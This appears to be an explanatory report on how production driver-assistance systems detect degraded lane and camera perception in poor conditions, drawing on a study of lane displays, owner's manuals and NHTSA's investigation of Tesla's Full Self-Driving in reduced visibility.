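Different makes broadcast the status in different forms. Toyota and Lexus send the state of the display itself. Hyundai sends a confidence level from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted 0 as "not detected". Honda sends a probability, to which they applied a threshold of 0.5. They treat all three forms as the displayed status, but the icon in a Hyundai or a Honda could in principle change at a different value.

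A trustworthy display should read "not detected" more often as the markings get harder to see, but the cars' displays did not do so consistently. Hyundai's read "not detected" in about 23% of seconds on faded markings, against 14% on clear ones, and Honda's in 9% against 5%. Toyota's figure instead fell from 31% on clear markings to 21% on faded ones, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. When something covered the markings, Toyota's figure rose to 55%, but Honda's fell.

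Yang and colleagues found that the make and model of the car predicted the display better than the road did. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction, the vehicle model alone scored 0.73. Adding the markings, light, road surface, traffic, speed and curvature raised the score only to 0.80. So much of what the driver reads off the icon depends on how the carmaker designed it.

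Toyota's odd result on faded paint becomes less odd once the share of "not detected" time is split into its two parts:

p = λ_loss / (λ_loss + λ_rec)

Here p is the long-run share of time in "not detected", λ_loss is the chance per second that the display switches to it, and λ_rec is the chance per second that it switches back. With a 1% chance of loss and a 4% chance of recovery each second, the display shows "not detected" 20% of the time, in spells averaging 25 seconds. With 5% and 20%, the share is the same but the spells average 5 seconds. On faded markings, Toyota's display switched to "not detected" about as often as on clear ones but seems to have switched back faster, so the share fell. Hyundai's median spell grew from 5 seconds to 14, while Honda's lasted 3 to 4 seconds whatever the markings. Drivers are more likely to notice longer spells, because a short one can end before they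 look down.

The study has little data on rain, with few seconds recorded on wet roads and none for Honda. Yang and colleagues estimate that a wet surface multiplies the odds of a "not detected" reading by 2.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 10.34. If the display reads "not detected" in 20% of seconds on dry roads, the estimate corresponds to 40% on wet roads, with an interval from 14% to 72%. The reading could therefore be much more common on wet roads or slightly less common. The most detailed evidence about false all-clears thus comes from mostly dry roads, and AAA devotes only that one sentence to alerts in its test with water on the glass.

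### Estimating silence without a right answer

A display can follow road conditions on average and still be wrong at a given moment. Yang and colleagues had no record of when the lane markings really were hard to perceive, so they used a method from medicine, where doctors may have several imperfect tests for a disease and no way to be certain who has it. If the tests make their mistakes independently, their pattern of agreement shows how accurate each one is. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because it sorts cases into classes that nobody observes directly.

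The study has three such tests for each second. The first is the car's display, which counts as positive when it reads "not detected". The second is openpilot's confidence in the lane lines, positive when it drops below 0.5. The third is the driver's steering, positive when the torque on the wheel within the next 3 seconds goes above a level that the vehicle exceeds only 5% of the time. Each test k has a sensitivity Se_k and a specificity Sp_k, and π is the share of seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. A result s_k is 1 if test k is positive and 0 if it is not. The model gives the probability of any combination of results s as

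P(s) = π · ∏ₖ Se_k^(s_k) · (1 − Se_k)^(1 − s_k) + (1 − π) · ∏ₖ (1 − Sp_k)^(s_k) · Sp_k^(1 − s_k)

The first half covers the degraded seconds, and the second half covers the rest. Within each half, the exponents determine which factor applies for each test, and the model multiplies the three factors.

The combination of most interest is a display that reads "detected", low confidence from openpilot and no hard steering. By the study's estimates, degraded seconds with this combination make up 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71, or 3.9%, of all driving in the sample. Seconds that were not degraded add 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94, or 0.7%. The total of 4.6% is close to the 4.4% in the recordings, and rounding can explain the gap. The estimates come from fitting the model, which means searching for the values that best reproduce how often each combination occurs.

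Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible combinations of results. The shares of those combinations add up to 100%, so only seven are independent, and the model has exactly seven unknowns. It can therefore match the data almost perfectly whether or not its assumptions hold, which leaves no data to check whether the errors are independent.

The two cameras' errors probably aren't independent, because both cameras face the same road and a scene that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The model then treats shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy and overestimates the display's performance. Yang and colleagues refitted the model with the dependence between the cameras' errors set at a quarter, a half and all of its maximum. The display's estimated overall sensitivity fell from 0.47 to 0.42, 0.39 and 0.45, respectively.

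The results by make below cover the 37,353 seconds that the researchers could use for this comparison. An episode is a stretch of at least 2 seconds in which openpilot's confidence stayed low.

| | All | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds | 13% | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| Sensitivity of the display | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| 95% interval | 0.34–0.62 | 0.20–0.67 | 0.33–0.63 | 0.75–0.89 |
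| Specificity of the display | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| "Not detected" readings that are true | 30% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Episodes the display never reported | half | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Silent seconds per hour of driving | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |

A silent second here is one in which the display reads "detected" while openpilot's confidence is low. The finding that the display misses about half of the low-confidence seconds does not depend on the model. In the raw counts, openpilot's confidence was low in 4,054 seconds, and the display read "not detected" in 1,818 of them, or 45%.

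When the display reported an episode, the median delay was zero seconds, or one second for Honda. In the other episodes it showed no change at any point, so a driver who sees no change at the start of a bad stretch has little reason to expect one later.

Honda's figures look much better, and Yang and colleagues take the gap between makes as a sign that more complete reporting is achievable. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model, in 80 clips with about 200 degraded seconds. Cars of different makes also drove on different roads. Honda's status is a probability thresholded at 0.5, much like openpilot's confidence, so some of the close agreement may come from comparing two quantities of the same kind.

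A more basic objection is that the study's estimate of when detection was "degraded" follows openpilot very closely. Openpilot's confidence was low in 80% of the degraded seconds and in only about 1% of the rest. But openpilot looks through a different part of the windshield and runs different software from the car's own system. If it lost a line that the car's camera could still see, the display was right to read "detected". Wang and colleagues, in their performance paper, consider openpilot generally more robust than the carmakers' software, which often uses older algorithms. If they are right, such cases should be uncommon, but they do not test this judgement. The safest reading of the 0.47 is that the display reported about half of the seconds in which the markings were hard for a good camera to make out. Only the carmakers' internal records could show how often the display still read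 "detected" when the car's own software had lost the line. Yang and colleagues suggest an easier check, in which people label the scenes by eye.

### What a "detected" reading is worth

Yang and colleagues report that 92% of "detected" readings fall in seconds without degradation. An icon that was always green would manage 87%, so the value of the display lies in the difference. By Bayes' rule, the chance that perception is degraded when the display reads "detected" is

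π(1 − Se) / [π(1 − Se) + (1 − π)Sp] = (0.13 × 0.53) / (0.13 × 0.53 + 0.87 × 0.84) ≈ 0.09

In this sample, a driver has a 13% chance of facing lane markings that are hard to perceive. When the dashboard shows a "detected" icon, that chance is about 9%, or about a third lower. A perfect display would lower the chance to zero. (The 92% implies 8% rather than 9%, and the difference is due to rounding.)

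The same calculation works for other conditions. A "detected" reading multiplies the odds of degradation by (1 − Se)/Sp = 0.63, and a "not detected" reading multiplies them by Se/(1 − Sp) = 2.9. The first row of the table represents easy driving and the last represents a stretch of motorway in heavy spray, but the shares in both rows are made up.

| Share of seconds degraded | After "detected" | After "not detected" |
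|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 6% |
| 13% | 9% | 30% |
| 50% | 39% | 75% |

The icon is least useful in spray, when the driver most needs it, because a "detected" reading there still leaves a 39% chance that perception is degraded. With Honda's figures the last row would be 18%, and with Toyota's 42%. These figures assume that the display's error rates stay the same in rain, but the study includes too few seconds in wet conditions to show whether they do.

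A "not detected" reading is more informative than a "detected" one, but drivers don't seem to act on either. Hard steering followed 27% of silent seconds, compared with 6% of seconds in which both systems detected the lane. This difference and a smaller one after "not detected" readings both disappeared once Yang and colleagues accounted for how sharply the road curved, because drivers were steering round bends.

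### When nobody is steering

A false all-clear matters less while the driver is steering, so Yang and colleagues split the silent seconds by steering torque. They counted the driver as in control if the average torque over the next 3 seconds was above the vehicle's median. Toyota's logs, which record whether the lane keeping is steering, support this threshold, at least for Toyota.

By this measure the driver was in control in 78% of silent seconds. Most of these were during sharp turns at low speed (median 29 km/h), where lane keeping is of little use. That leaves 48 seconds per hour of driving when the lane perception was doubtful, the display showed "detected" and the driver was applying little steering. About two thirds of those seconds were on straight road.

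The researchers then measured the standard deviation of the car's position in the lane over the next 3 seconds. They compared this with periods when the driver was also not steering but openpilot was detecting the lane.

| Driver not in control | Openpilot's confidence normal | Silent second |
|---|---|---|
| Median variation over 3 s | 4.2 cm | 12.2 cm |
| Car moves sideways by more than 50 cm | 6% | 46% |
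| The same, straight road only | 3% | 36% |

The raw variation is almost three times as large after a silent second. But the two groups were driving in different places, at median speeds of 36 km/h in the silent seconds and 92 km/h in the others. After adjustment for speed, the curve of the road and the vehicle model, the difference shrinks to 5.4 centimetres, or about 60% (interval 3.8 to 7.0 centimetres). On straight road it is 6.4 centimetres. A few extra centimetres are harmless, but the swings of more than half a metre are more of a concern because a centred car has only about 0.9 metres to the line.

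These figures come from 500 seconds of driving, of which 55 were on highways and none on a wet surface. Silence while nobody was steering happened mostly in urban areas at moderate speed. On highways, the extra variation was 4.0 centimetres, with an interval from 0.4 to 7.6, so the effect probably exists there, but its size is uncertain.

Some of the extra movement in the silent seconds may also be measurement noise. Yang and colleagues took the car's position from openpilot's lane lines, which get noisier when openpilot's confidence is low, and they used that low confidence to define a silent second. They reply that the difference is just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings should be most accurate. This evidence is limited because openpilot's confidence was low in those silent seconds too, however clear the paint looked on the video. The project also chose the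 clips partly because the car had drifted, which further complicates the result. Yang and colleagues call the result an association and propose repeating the measurement with high-precision positioning matched to a lane-level map, which would give the car's path without relying on any camera.

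## How do cars on sale detect that their sensing is degraded?

The software in a production car infers how well the car perceives its lane from indirect evidence, such as the wiper speed, the sharpness of the camera image or the lane detector's confidence, because no sensor measures this directly. Owner's manuals describe many of the triggers and how the car responds, but they rarely give thresholds or error rates.

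### Wipers, rain sensors and temperature

The simplest way for a car to detect heavy rain is to check how fast its wipers are running. Steering Assist, the lane centring function in Nissan's 2025 Qashqai, cancels itself after the wipers have run at high speed for more than about 10 seconds. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 300 metres in that time.

Other makers set a different wiper limit, or none. Honda's online guide *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)* lists no wiper condition, but in the Honda e, a small electric car, lane keeping works only when the wipers are not at high speed. A 2016 manual for Acura, Honda's luxury brand, had a stricter rule, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)*. Any continuous wiping suspended the function, even if the automatic setting had started the wipers, so lane keeping would have switched off in ordinary steady rain.

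A rain sensor sets the speed of automatic wipers. A typical sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen from inside at about 45 degrees. Dry glass reflects all of this light, because the angle is above the critical angle of arcsin(1/1.5), or about 42 degrees. Where a drop touches the glass, the critical angle rises to arcsin(1.33/1.5), or about 62 degrees, and light escapes into the water. The less light returns to the sensor, the faster the wipers run.

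Wiper speed indicates how much water is on a small patch of glass, which is only loosely related to how visible the lane markings are. Drizzle can hide worn, flat paint at night while the wipers barely move. In AAA's spray test, the wipers ran at medium speed, so a rule that switches assistance off at high wiper speed would not have triggered, even though some of the cars were leaving their lanes.

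Several makers also monitor the camera's temperature. Mazda's *System Operation* describes a lane assist that cancels itself and shows an amber indication when the camera is too hot or too cold. Nissan's steering function in the Leaf resumes by itself once the interior cools. Temperature is easy to measure, but a camera at a working temperature may still lack a clear view of the road.

### Testing the camera image

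Software can also test the picture itself. The made-up brightness values below come from four neighbouring pixels across the edge of a lane marking.

| | Brightness | Steepest step | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 40, 40, 160, 160 | 120 | 120 |
| Blurred by water | 40, 80, 120, 160 | 40 | 120 |
| Fog | 120, 120, 150, 150 | 30 | 30 |

Blur and fog both reduce the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, but only fog also narrows the range between the darkest and brightest parts of the image, so measuring both can distinguish blur from fog. Mud on the glass produces a patch that hardly changes from one image to the next while the rest of the scene moves. A real test would apply such measures to many parts of the image and average them over time.

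Carmakers can also train a neural network to recognise poor pictures. Tesla appears to do this, because NHTSA asks in its letter about the training data and classification thresholds of two components called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker.

Tesla's *Troubleshooting Alerts* describes an alert that appears when a front camera is blocked or blinded. The listed causes include rain, fog, snow, dew, glare, darkness, condensation and "monotonous environmental features", such as tunnel walls and highway dividers. A plain wall can evidently trigger the same alert as a blocked lens, presumably because both give the software a picture with little detail. A separate alert covers a hazy residue on the windscreen.

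### The lane detector's own confidence

The software can fail to find the lane even in a clear picture, so the lane detector usually gives each line a confidence score. It can base the score on how many edge points fit the line, whether the left and right lines are a plausible distance apart, and whether they stay in roughly the same place from one picture to the next. A neural network can also produce the score directly. The Hyundai confidence levels and Honda probabilities in the study of lane displays are scores of this kind.

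Two detectors can produce very different scores for the same road. Yang and colleagues measured how well the cars' displays agreed with openpilot's confidence, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.21 overall, ranging from 0.12 for Toyota to 0.57 for Honda.

A low score can lead to different responses even within one car. The 2025 Nissan Leaf puts its steering assistance on standby when the markings on both sides disappear, and restarts it automatically. If the camera cannot detect the markings correctly for a longer period, for instance because of a snow rut or reflections on a rainy day, the car cancels the function and the driver has to set it again.

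Manuals list much broader weather limits than these tests can detect. Honda says its lane keeping may not work in rain, fog, snow, low sun or at night, or when there is a film of water on the road. None of the tests above measures a film of water. At night, the Honda in Yang and colleagues' sample showed "not detected" in only 1 of 1,475 seconds. That may well be correct, because dry markings stand out in headlights, but it shows that a car does not necessarily report the conditions its manual lists as limits.

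### Radar blockage and disagreement between sensors

A moving car's radar normally receives echoes from vehicles, signs, guardrails and the road. If these nearly disappear while the wheels are still turning, the software can infer that slush or ice is covering the sensor. A strong, constant echo from very close by is further evidence. An empty road across open country also returns few echoes, so the software has to wait before it concludes that the radar is blocked.

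Sensors can also check each other when they measure the same quantity. If two sensors give values a and b, with typical errors σₐ and σ_b, the software can calculate

z = |a − b| / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)

Suppose the camera puts the car ahead at 40 metres, with a typical error of 3 metres, and the radar puts it at 52 metres, with a typical error of 0.5 metres. Then z is about 3.9. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gap that large should occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons, so probably either one sensor is wrong or the two are measuring different vehicles, but the calculation does not show which.

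This check does little for lane keeping, because radar can't detect paint. The path of the traffic ahead could serve as a rough check on the camera's lane, but Toyota's *LTA (Lane Tracing Assist)* instead describes a function that steers by the path of surrounding vehicles when lane lines are hard to see. Steering assistance can therefore continue after the camera loses the lines, and the driver may not feel any change.

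### What the car does when it detects trouble

Driver assistance systems respond to degraded sensing with anything from a line of text to a complete shutdown. Ford described the responses of its 2019 to 2022 models in slides it submitted to NHTSA. Manuals.online reproduces the conditions for EyeSight, Subaru's camera-based system, from a 2022 manual.

| Trigger | Response | Return to service |
|---|---|---|
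| Nissan: fast wipers, or markings wrongly detected for some time | Message, double chime, steering off | Driver switches it on again |
| Nissan: markings lost on both sides | Double chime, steering on standby | Automatic |
| Honda: lane lines lost | Green lines turn white or disappear; optional beep | Automatic |
| Tesla: front camera blocked or blinded | Message; cruise control and steering unavailable | When the view clears |
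| Ford: front camera blocked | Message; adaptive cruise control continues | Does not stop |
| Ford: front radar blocked | Adaptive cruise control and lane centring stop, with a chime | Driver re-engages after the blockage clears |
| Subaru: heavy rain, blizzard or thick fog | Temporary stop | After a short drive in better conditions |

When a Ford's camera is blocked, adaptive cruise control keeps running but is less able to follow a vehicle through curves and to detect stopped vehicles. Ford specifies a chime when the camera has a fault but mentions none when dirt blocks it, so a driver who misses the text message could be using a weaker system without knowing it. A blocked radar, by contrast, stops adaptive cruise control. Lane centring then stops too, even if the camera can detect both lane lines, because it works only while adaptive cruise control is running.

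Honda drivers can turn off the beep that sounds when the car suspends steering assistance. The only sign is then a change in the lines on the gauge.

When Ford's lane centring can no longer provide support, it shows a red "Resume Control" warning with a sound if the driver's eyes are off the road or their hands are off the wheel. If the driver is attentive, the function cancels without that warning. None of the responses in the table involves slowing the car, though Tesla's driver assistance may do this, since NHTSA asks in its letter about false slowdowns related to reduced visibility.

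A car can also detect a problem without telling the driver. Tessie's *APP_w331_fsdDegradedUnavailable*, an entry in a third-party list of Tesla alert codes, says Full Self-Driving may not work as expected because of a sensor error. Service staff can see the alert, but the car displays no message. The list is unofficial and the cause is a sensor error, not weather, so this is only weak evidence of how a car might handle degraded sensing.

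### When to switch off, and when to switch on again

Most of these tests produce a continuously varying number, which the software has to turn into a decision. For example, it might rate the view from 0 to 100 and switch off lane centring below 40. In traffic, each burst of spray could then push the rating below 40 for a second before the wiper restores it, so lane centring would keep switching off and on.

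Engineers can keep the function from repeatedly switching on and off by requiring a minimum duration and setting a higher threshold for switching back on than for switching off. The gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis. For example, the function might switch off after 3 seconds below 40 and become available again after 5 seconds above 60. It would then stay on through a two-second burst of spray. After a longer burst, steering would stay off if the recovery reached only 50.

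Nissan's 10 seconds of fast wiping is a minimum duration of this kind. Ford's slides describe separate levels for cancelling a function and making it available again, though for hot brakes. Adaptive cruise control cancels when the estimated brake temperature reaches one threshold and stays unavailable until it falls below a second. Tessie's *APP_w210_camObstrcted* gives a clearing time of 5 seconds for a Tesla alert about obstructed front cameras.

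A car can avoid many false alerts by waiting until a test has signalled degradation for a minimum time. If a test wrongly signals degradation in 2% of seconds, and each second's error is independent, it produces 72 false seconds an hour. Three false seconds in a row have a probability of 0.02³, so they occur about once in 35 hours. The real benefit is smaller because the errors are not independent, since low sun or a plain tunnel wall can cause them for much longer than three seconds.

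A three-second rule delays the alert, so the drifting car in the motorway example would reach the line before the driver was warned. Other steps can add to this delay. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, to decide whether to stay engaged, to alert the driver, and to disengage.

### Why rare degradation leads to false alerts

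Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1% of driving is degraded, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. With π for the share of degraded driving, the share of alert time that is true is

PPV = Se·π / [Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)] = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198) ≈ 0.31

In 100 hours of driving, the detector correctly signals degradation in 54 of the 60 degraded minutes. It also falsely signals degradation in 119 of the other 5,940 minutes.

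The driver's impression may be even worse, because people notice how many alerts they get more than how long the alerts last. If each true alert lasts a minute and each false one lasts 5 seconds, the 100 hours contain 54 true alerts and about 1,400 false ones, so fewer than 4% of the alerts are true.

The maker can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, so that the detector alerts only on stronger evidence. The table shows the effect over the same 100 hours, on the assumption that the detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for degraded driving and one for the rest.

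| Specificity | Sensitivity | False alert time | Silent degraded time | Alert time that is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 119 min | 6 min | 31% |
| 99% | 84% | 59 min | 9 min | 46% |
| 99.5% | 78% | 30 min | 13 min | 61% |
| 99.9% | 60% | 6 min | 24 min | 86% |

From the first row to the last, false alerts fall by 95% and silence quadruples. Carmakers have good reasons to prefer the lower rows. A false alert can disable a function the customer has paid for, on a road where they can see that nothing is wrong. A silent failure usually passes unnoticed because the driver is steering or the markings soon reappear, and at Level 2 the driver must supervise anyway.

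Little public evidence shows how carmakers weigh false alerts against missed ones. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked what the company changed from April 2023 onward to reduce false detections and unnecessary slowdowns in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the number of true detections and misses. It also asked for the confidence value that triggers each driver alert. The questions show that NHTSA takes the trade-off seriously, but they don't establish that Tesla accepted more missed alerts in exchange for fewer false ones.

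An alert that is usually false can still be worth giving. If a false alert costs F, a missed one costs M, and p is the probability that perception is degraded, alerting is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

At a probability of 31%, this holds if a miss is more than about 2.2 times as costly as a false alert. A company that weighs customer complaints and a regulator that weighs crashes could therefore choose different thresholds for the same detector. (The formula leaves out the effect of repeated false alerts on how drivers respond to later ones, which raises F.)

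High thresholds don't fully explain the silence, though. The lane displays in Yang and colleagues' sample missed about half of the degraded seconds, yet they also falsely reported degradation in about 16% of the other seconds (a specificity of 84%). Under the bell-curve assumption, the averages of the two sets of scores would be about 0.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.3 in the example above. Raising such a display's specificity to 98% would cut its sensitivity from 47% to about 13%. Lowering the threshold would catch more degradation but add false reports. The lane icon is not a dedicated weather alert, and the estimates depend heavily on openpilot, but they suggest that these displays need better evidence of degradation more than a different threshold.

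### Why self-detection fails

Image tests usually use the same camera as the lane detector, so one feature of the picture can make both fail. If a lane detector fails in 10% of difficult scenes and a monitor misses 10% of those failures, 1% of the scenes produce a silent failure. But if the same feature affects both, the monitor can miss nearly all of the failures, and the silent share can approach 10%. For example, the bright reflection of a lamp on wet asphalt has sharp edges and high contrast, so the picture can pass the tests for blur and fog while the lane detector follows the reflection.

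The lane detector's confidence is no safeguard if the detector itself is mistaken. Many neural networks turn their internal scores into probabilities by comparing the available answers. With a score of 4 for "marking" and 0 for "no marking", the probability of a marking is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) ≈ 0.98

The 98% means only that "marking" scored much higher than the alternative. The network has no third answer for "unlike anything in the training pictures", so one that has seen few snowy roads can give a high probability that the edge of a tyre track is a marking. Makers acknowledge this kind of error in their manuals. Honda warns that its system may mistake kerbs and guardrails for lane lines, and Nissan warns that its camera may detect markings incorrectly when water, dirt or snow covers them.

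A test that looks for sudden changes can miss a gradual decline. If rain builds up steadily over ten minutes and visibility falls from 200 to 50 metres, a road marking 40 metres ahead loses more than four fifths of its contrast. Within any 5 seconds, however, the loss is only about 1.5%, so a test for a 20% drop in that time never triggers. Spray from a lorry could cause a 20% drop in a second. A fixed minimum contrast would eventually catch the gradual decline, but the maker would have to set it low enough to avoid alerts on every road with faded paint.

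Finally, a clear lens does not mean that the lane markings are visible. After snowfall, the camera can pass every test for blockage, blur and fog while snow covers the markings. Only the lane detector can then register that the markings are missing, and it may mistake a tyre track for one. Even a correct "not detected" is ambiguous, because a road that never had markings gives the same result. To distinguish hidden markings from absent ones, the car needs information from outside the camera image, such as a map that shows where the lines should be.

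## What has the US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving found?

The most detailed public case on how a carmaker's system detects degraded sensor performance concerns Tesla's partial automation system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA found that, in the crashes it has reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras had lost their view or alerted the driver only just before impact. The agency has not decided whether this is a safety defect.

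The investigation concerns glare, fog and airborne dust. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA defined reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, and added in a footnote that wipers may clear "general rain". But wipers clear only the glass, so spray in the air could arguably still count as reduced visibility. The investigation provides indirect evidence about rain, and it deals mainly with failures to detect vehicles and people, not lane markings.

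### Cameras only, and a death in Arizona

In mid-2021, Tesla began moving its cars from a combination of cameras and radar to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the case, Tesla developed a degradation detection system during this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Without radar, FSD has no other type of sensor covering the road ahead, so it depends heavily on detecting when the cameras cannot see.

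On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD hit and killed a pedestrian. CBS News identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y and the place as Rimrock, Arizona. Notebookcheck lists two later crashes in which a Model 3 collided with another car, one in Nipton, California, in January 2024 and one in Red Mills, Virginia, in March 2024.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. NHTSA does not explicitly say that the report prompted this work, but in the same summary it refers to updates Tesla made in response to known crashes.

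Carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver assistance under a Standing General Order, and these reports are NHTSA's main source of such cases. In August 2025, the agency opened a separate audit of Tesla's reporting. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes.

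The visibility case began on 17 October 2024, when NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering four crashes and an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the alleged defect as a failure of "system engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 the agency had narrowed this to a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. A car that drove into fog at full speed after a loud, early alert might therefore count as defective under the 2024 wording but not the later one.

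### Nine crashes and late alerts

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to a Reuters report relayed by Just Auto, the agency must take this step before it can pursue a recall, though Teslarati (2026) notes that it does not guarantee one. NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists 3,203,754 vehicles, about a third more than before the upgrade. The new total includes two more model years, so the increase is not evidence that the problem has spread.

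By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It learned of seven from Standing General Order or media reports and two from Tesla. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD had missed common conditions that were impairing its cameras, had not alerted the driver until just before impact, or both.

NHTSA does not say how many crashes involved no detection and how many involved a late alert, though the two need different remedies. It has not published alert times either. As a rough guide, a driver doing 110 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 113 metres to stop. The alert would have to come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle at that speed.

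Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, again with missing or late alerts. In each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. One poor camera image can cause the car both to miss a vehicle and to fail to warn in time that it can't see.

Tesla told NHTSA that its update to the detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. This is the company's own analysis, and "affected" could mean anything from a slightly earlier alert to an avoided crash. NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about both the original detector and the updated version. In March 2026, 21 months after Tesla began work on the update, the agency still had no information on when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

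The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla described limitations in its internal data and labelling that kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period, but gives no estimate of how many crashes are missing. It is also analysing six more recent incidents, not included in the nine, that may be related.

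### The questions in the July 2026 letter

NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 numbered requests for information, which are not findings against Tesla. The agency also explains its concern about drivers, writing that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate they "may have been unaware" that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for stepping in.

One of NHTSA's requests, which Electrek (2026) singled out in its coverage, concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" that Tesla handed over during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It asks for the related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design change. The document is not public. Its title suggests that someone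 at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it doesn't show when they wrote it, which situations they meant or whether their colleagues agreed.

NHTSA has also asked Tesla why it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether it studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. Tesla may have had a reasonable motive, such as reducing the annoyance of frequent false alerts, but a driver who is looking at the road, as they should be, can miss a yellow message without a sound. The change cannot explain the Rimrock crash, which happened in 2023.

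For each crash, NHTSA asks how many visibility alerts the car produced during that drive, and how many were visual only, visual with sound, or not shown to the driver. It also asks how long before the crash the last alert came. With these records, NHTSA could tell whether the car failed to detect the fog or detected it without alerting the driver.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks how well the detector works, requesting the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for two components, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. From these counts, the agency could calculate the detector's sensitivity and specificity, which Yang and colleagues had to estimate indirectly for other makes.

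Such counts could still mislead if Tesla's test data contain far more bad weather than ordinary driving does. The detector in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, was right in only 31% of its alert time because degradation was rare. On a test set in which half the images are degraded, it would be right in

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) ≈ 98%

of its alerts. NHTSA appears alert to this kind of problem, because it also asks for the size of each data set and the number of examples showing fog, glare and dust.

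A further request covers fifteen public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Yet Tesla's troubleshooting guide lists all three among the conditions that can block or blind a front camera.

Other examples concern driver attention more than weather. When a user asked about texting while using FSD, Musk answered "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso with the steering wheel out of reach. But a footnote on Tesla's website says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

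NHTSA asks whether each statement matches what FSD can do and whether it implies more automation than the car has. If drivers believe that FSD copes with whiteouts, the lack of a warning in fog will seem to confirm it. The letter gives no evidence that any driver in the nine crashes had seen these posts. NHTSA separately asks Tesla what it knows about its customers' expectations.

### Cameras alone, or cameras and radar?

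Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reproduces a post in which Musk defended dropping radar by saying that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He was claiming that radar added more confusion than information. He also argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be enough.

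In theory, an extra sensor need not make an estimate worse. If a camera and a radar measure the distance to the same car with independent errors of typical size σ_c and σ_r, the best weighted average has an error of

σ = 1 / √(1/σ_c² + 1/σ_r²)

If the camera's error is 3 metres and the radar's is 0.5 metres, the combined error is 0.49 metres. If fog raises the camera's error to 12 metres, the combined error rises to only 0.50 metres. But the formula requires reliable estimates of both errors, and the software must correctly establish that both sensors are measuring the same object. If it mistakes an echo from a bridge for a stopped car, the car may brake on an empty road. Musk's objection therefore makes sense for software that can't reliably match echoes to objects, and Tesla had reason to worry about false braking.

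A person driving into fog can tell that they can't see far and can slow down. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD can also detect when visibility is poor, which takes more than good cameras.

Tesla's other answer is a technique it calls "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, the company said on an earnings call in April 2025 that this technique eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The name suggests that FSD uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. Suppose a sensor reads from 0 to 4,095 and the processing turns everything above 3,000 white. A lorry at 3,400 in front of a sky at 3,900 would disappear from the picture, but their raw readings would still differ by 500. But if the sun pushed both readings to 4,095, the raw data would show no difference either.

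Even if the claim holds for glare, fog and dust remain a problem because they reduce contrast before the light reaches the lens. NHTSA asks for test results in reduced visibility, a list of the cars that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. It also asks whether Tesla changed the detector's thresholds because of the feature. If Tesla had made the detector less likely to alert because it assumed the cameras could now handle glare, any error in that assumption would cause more silent failures.

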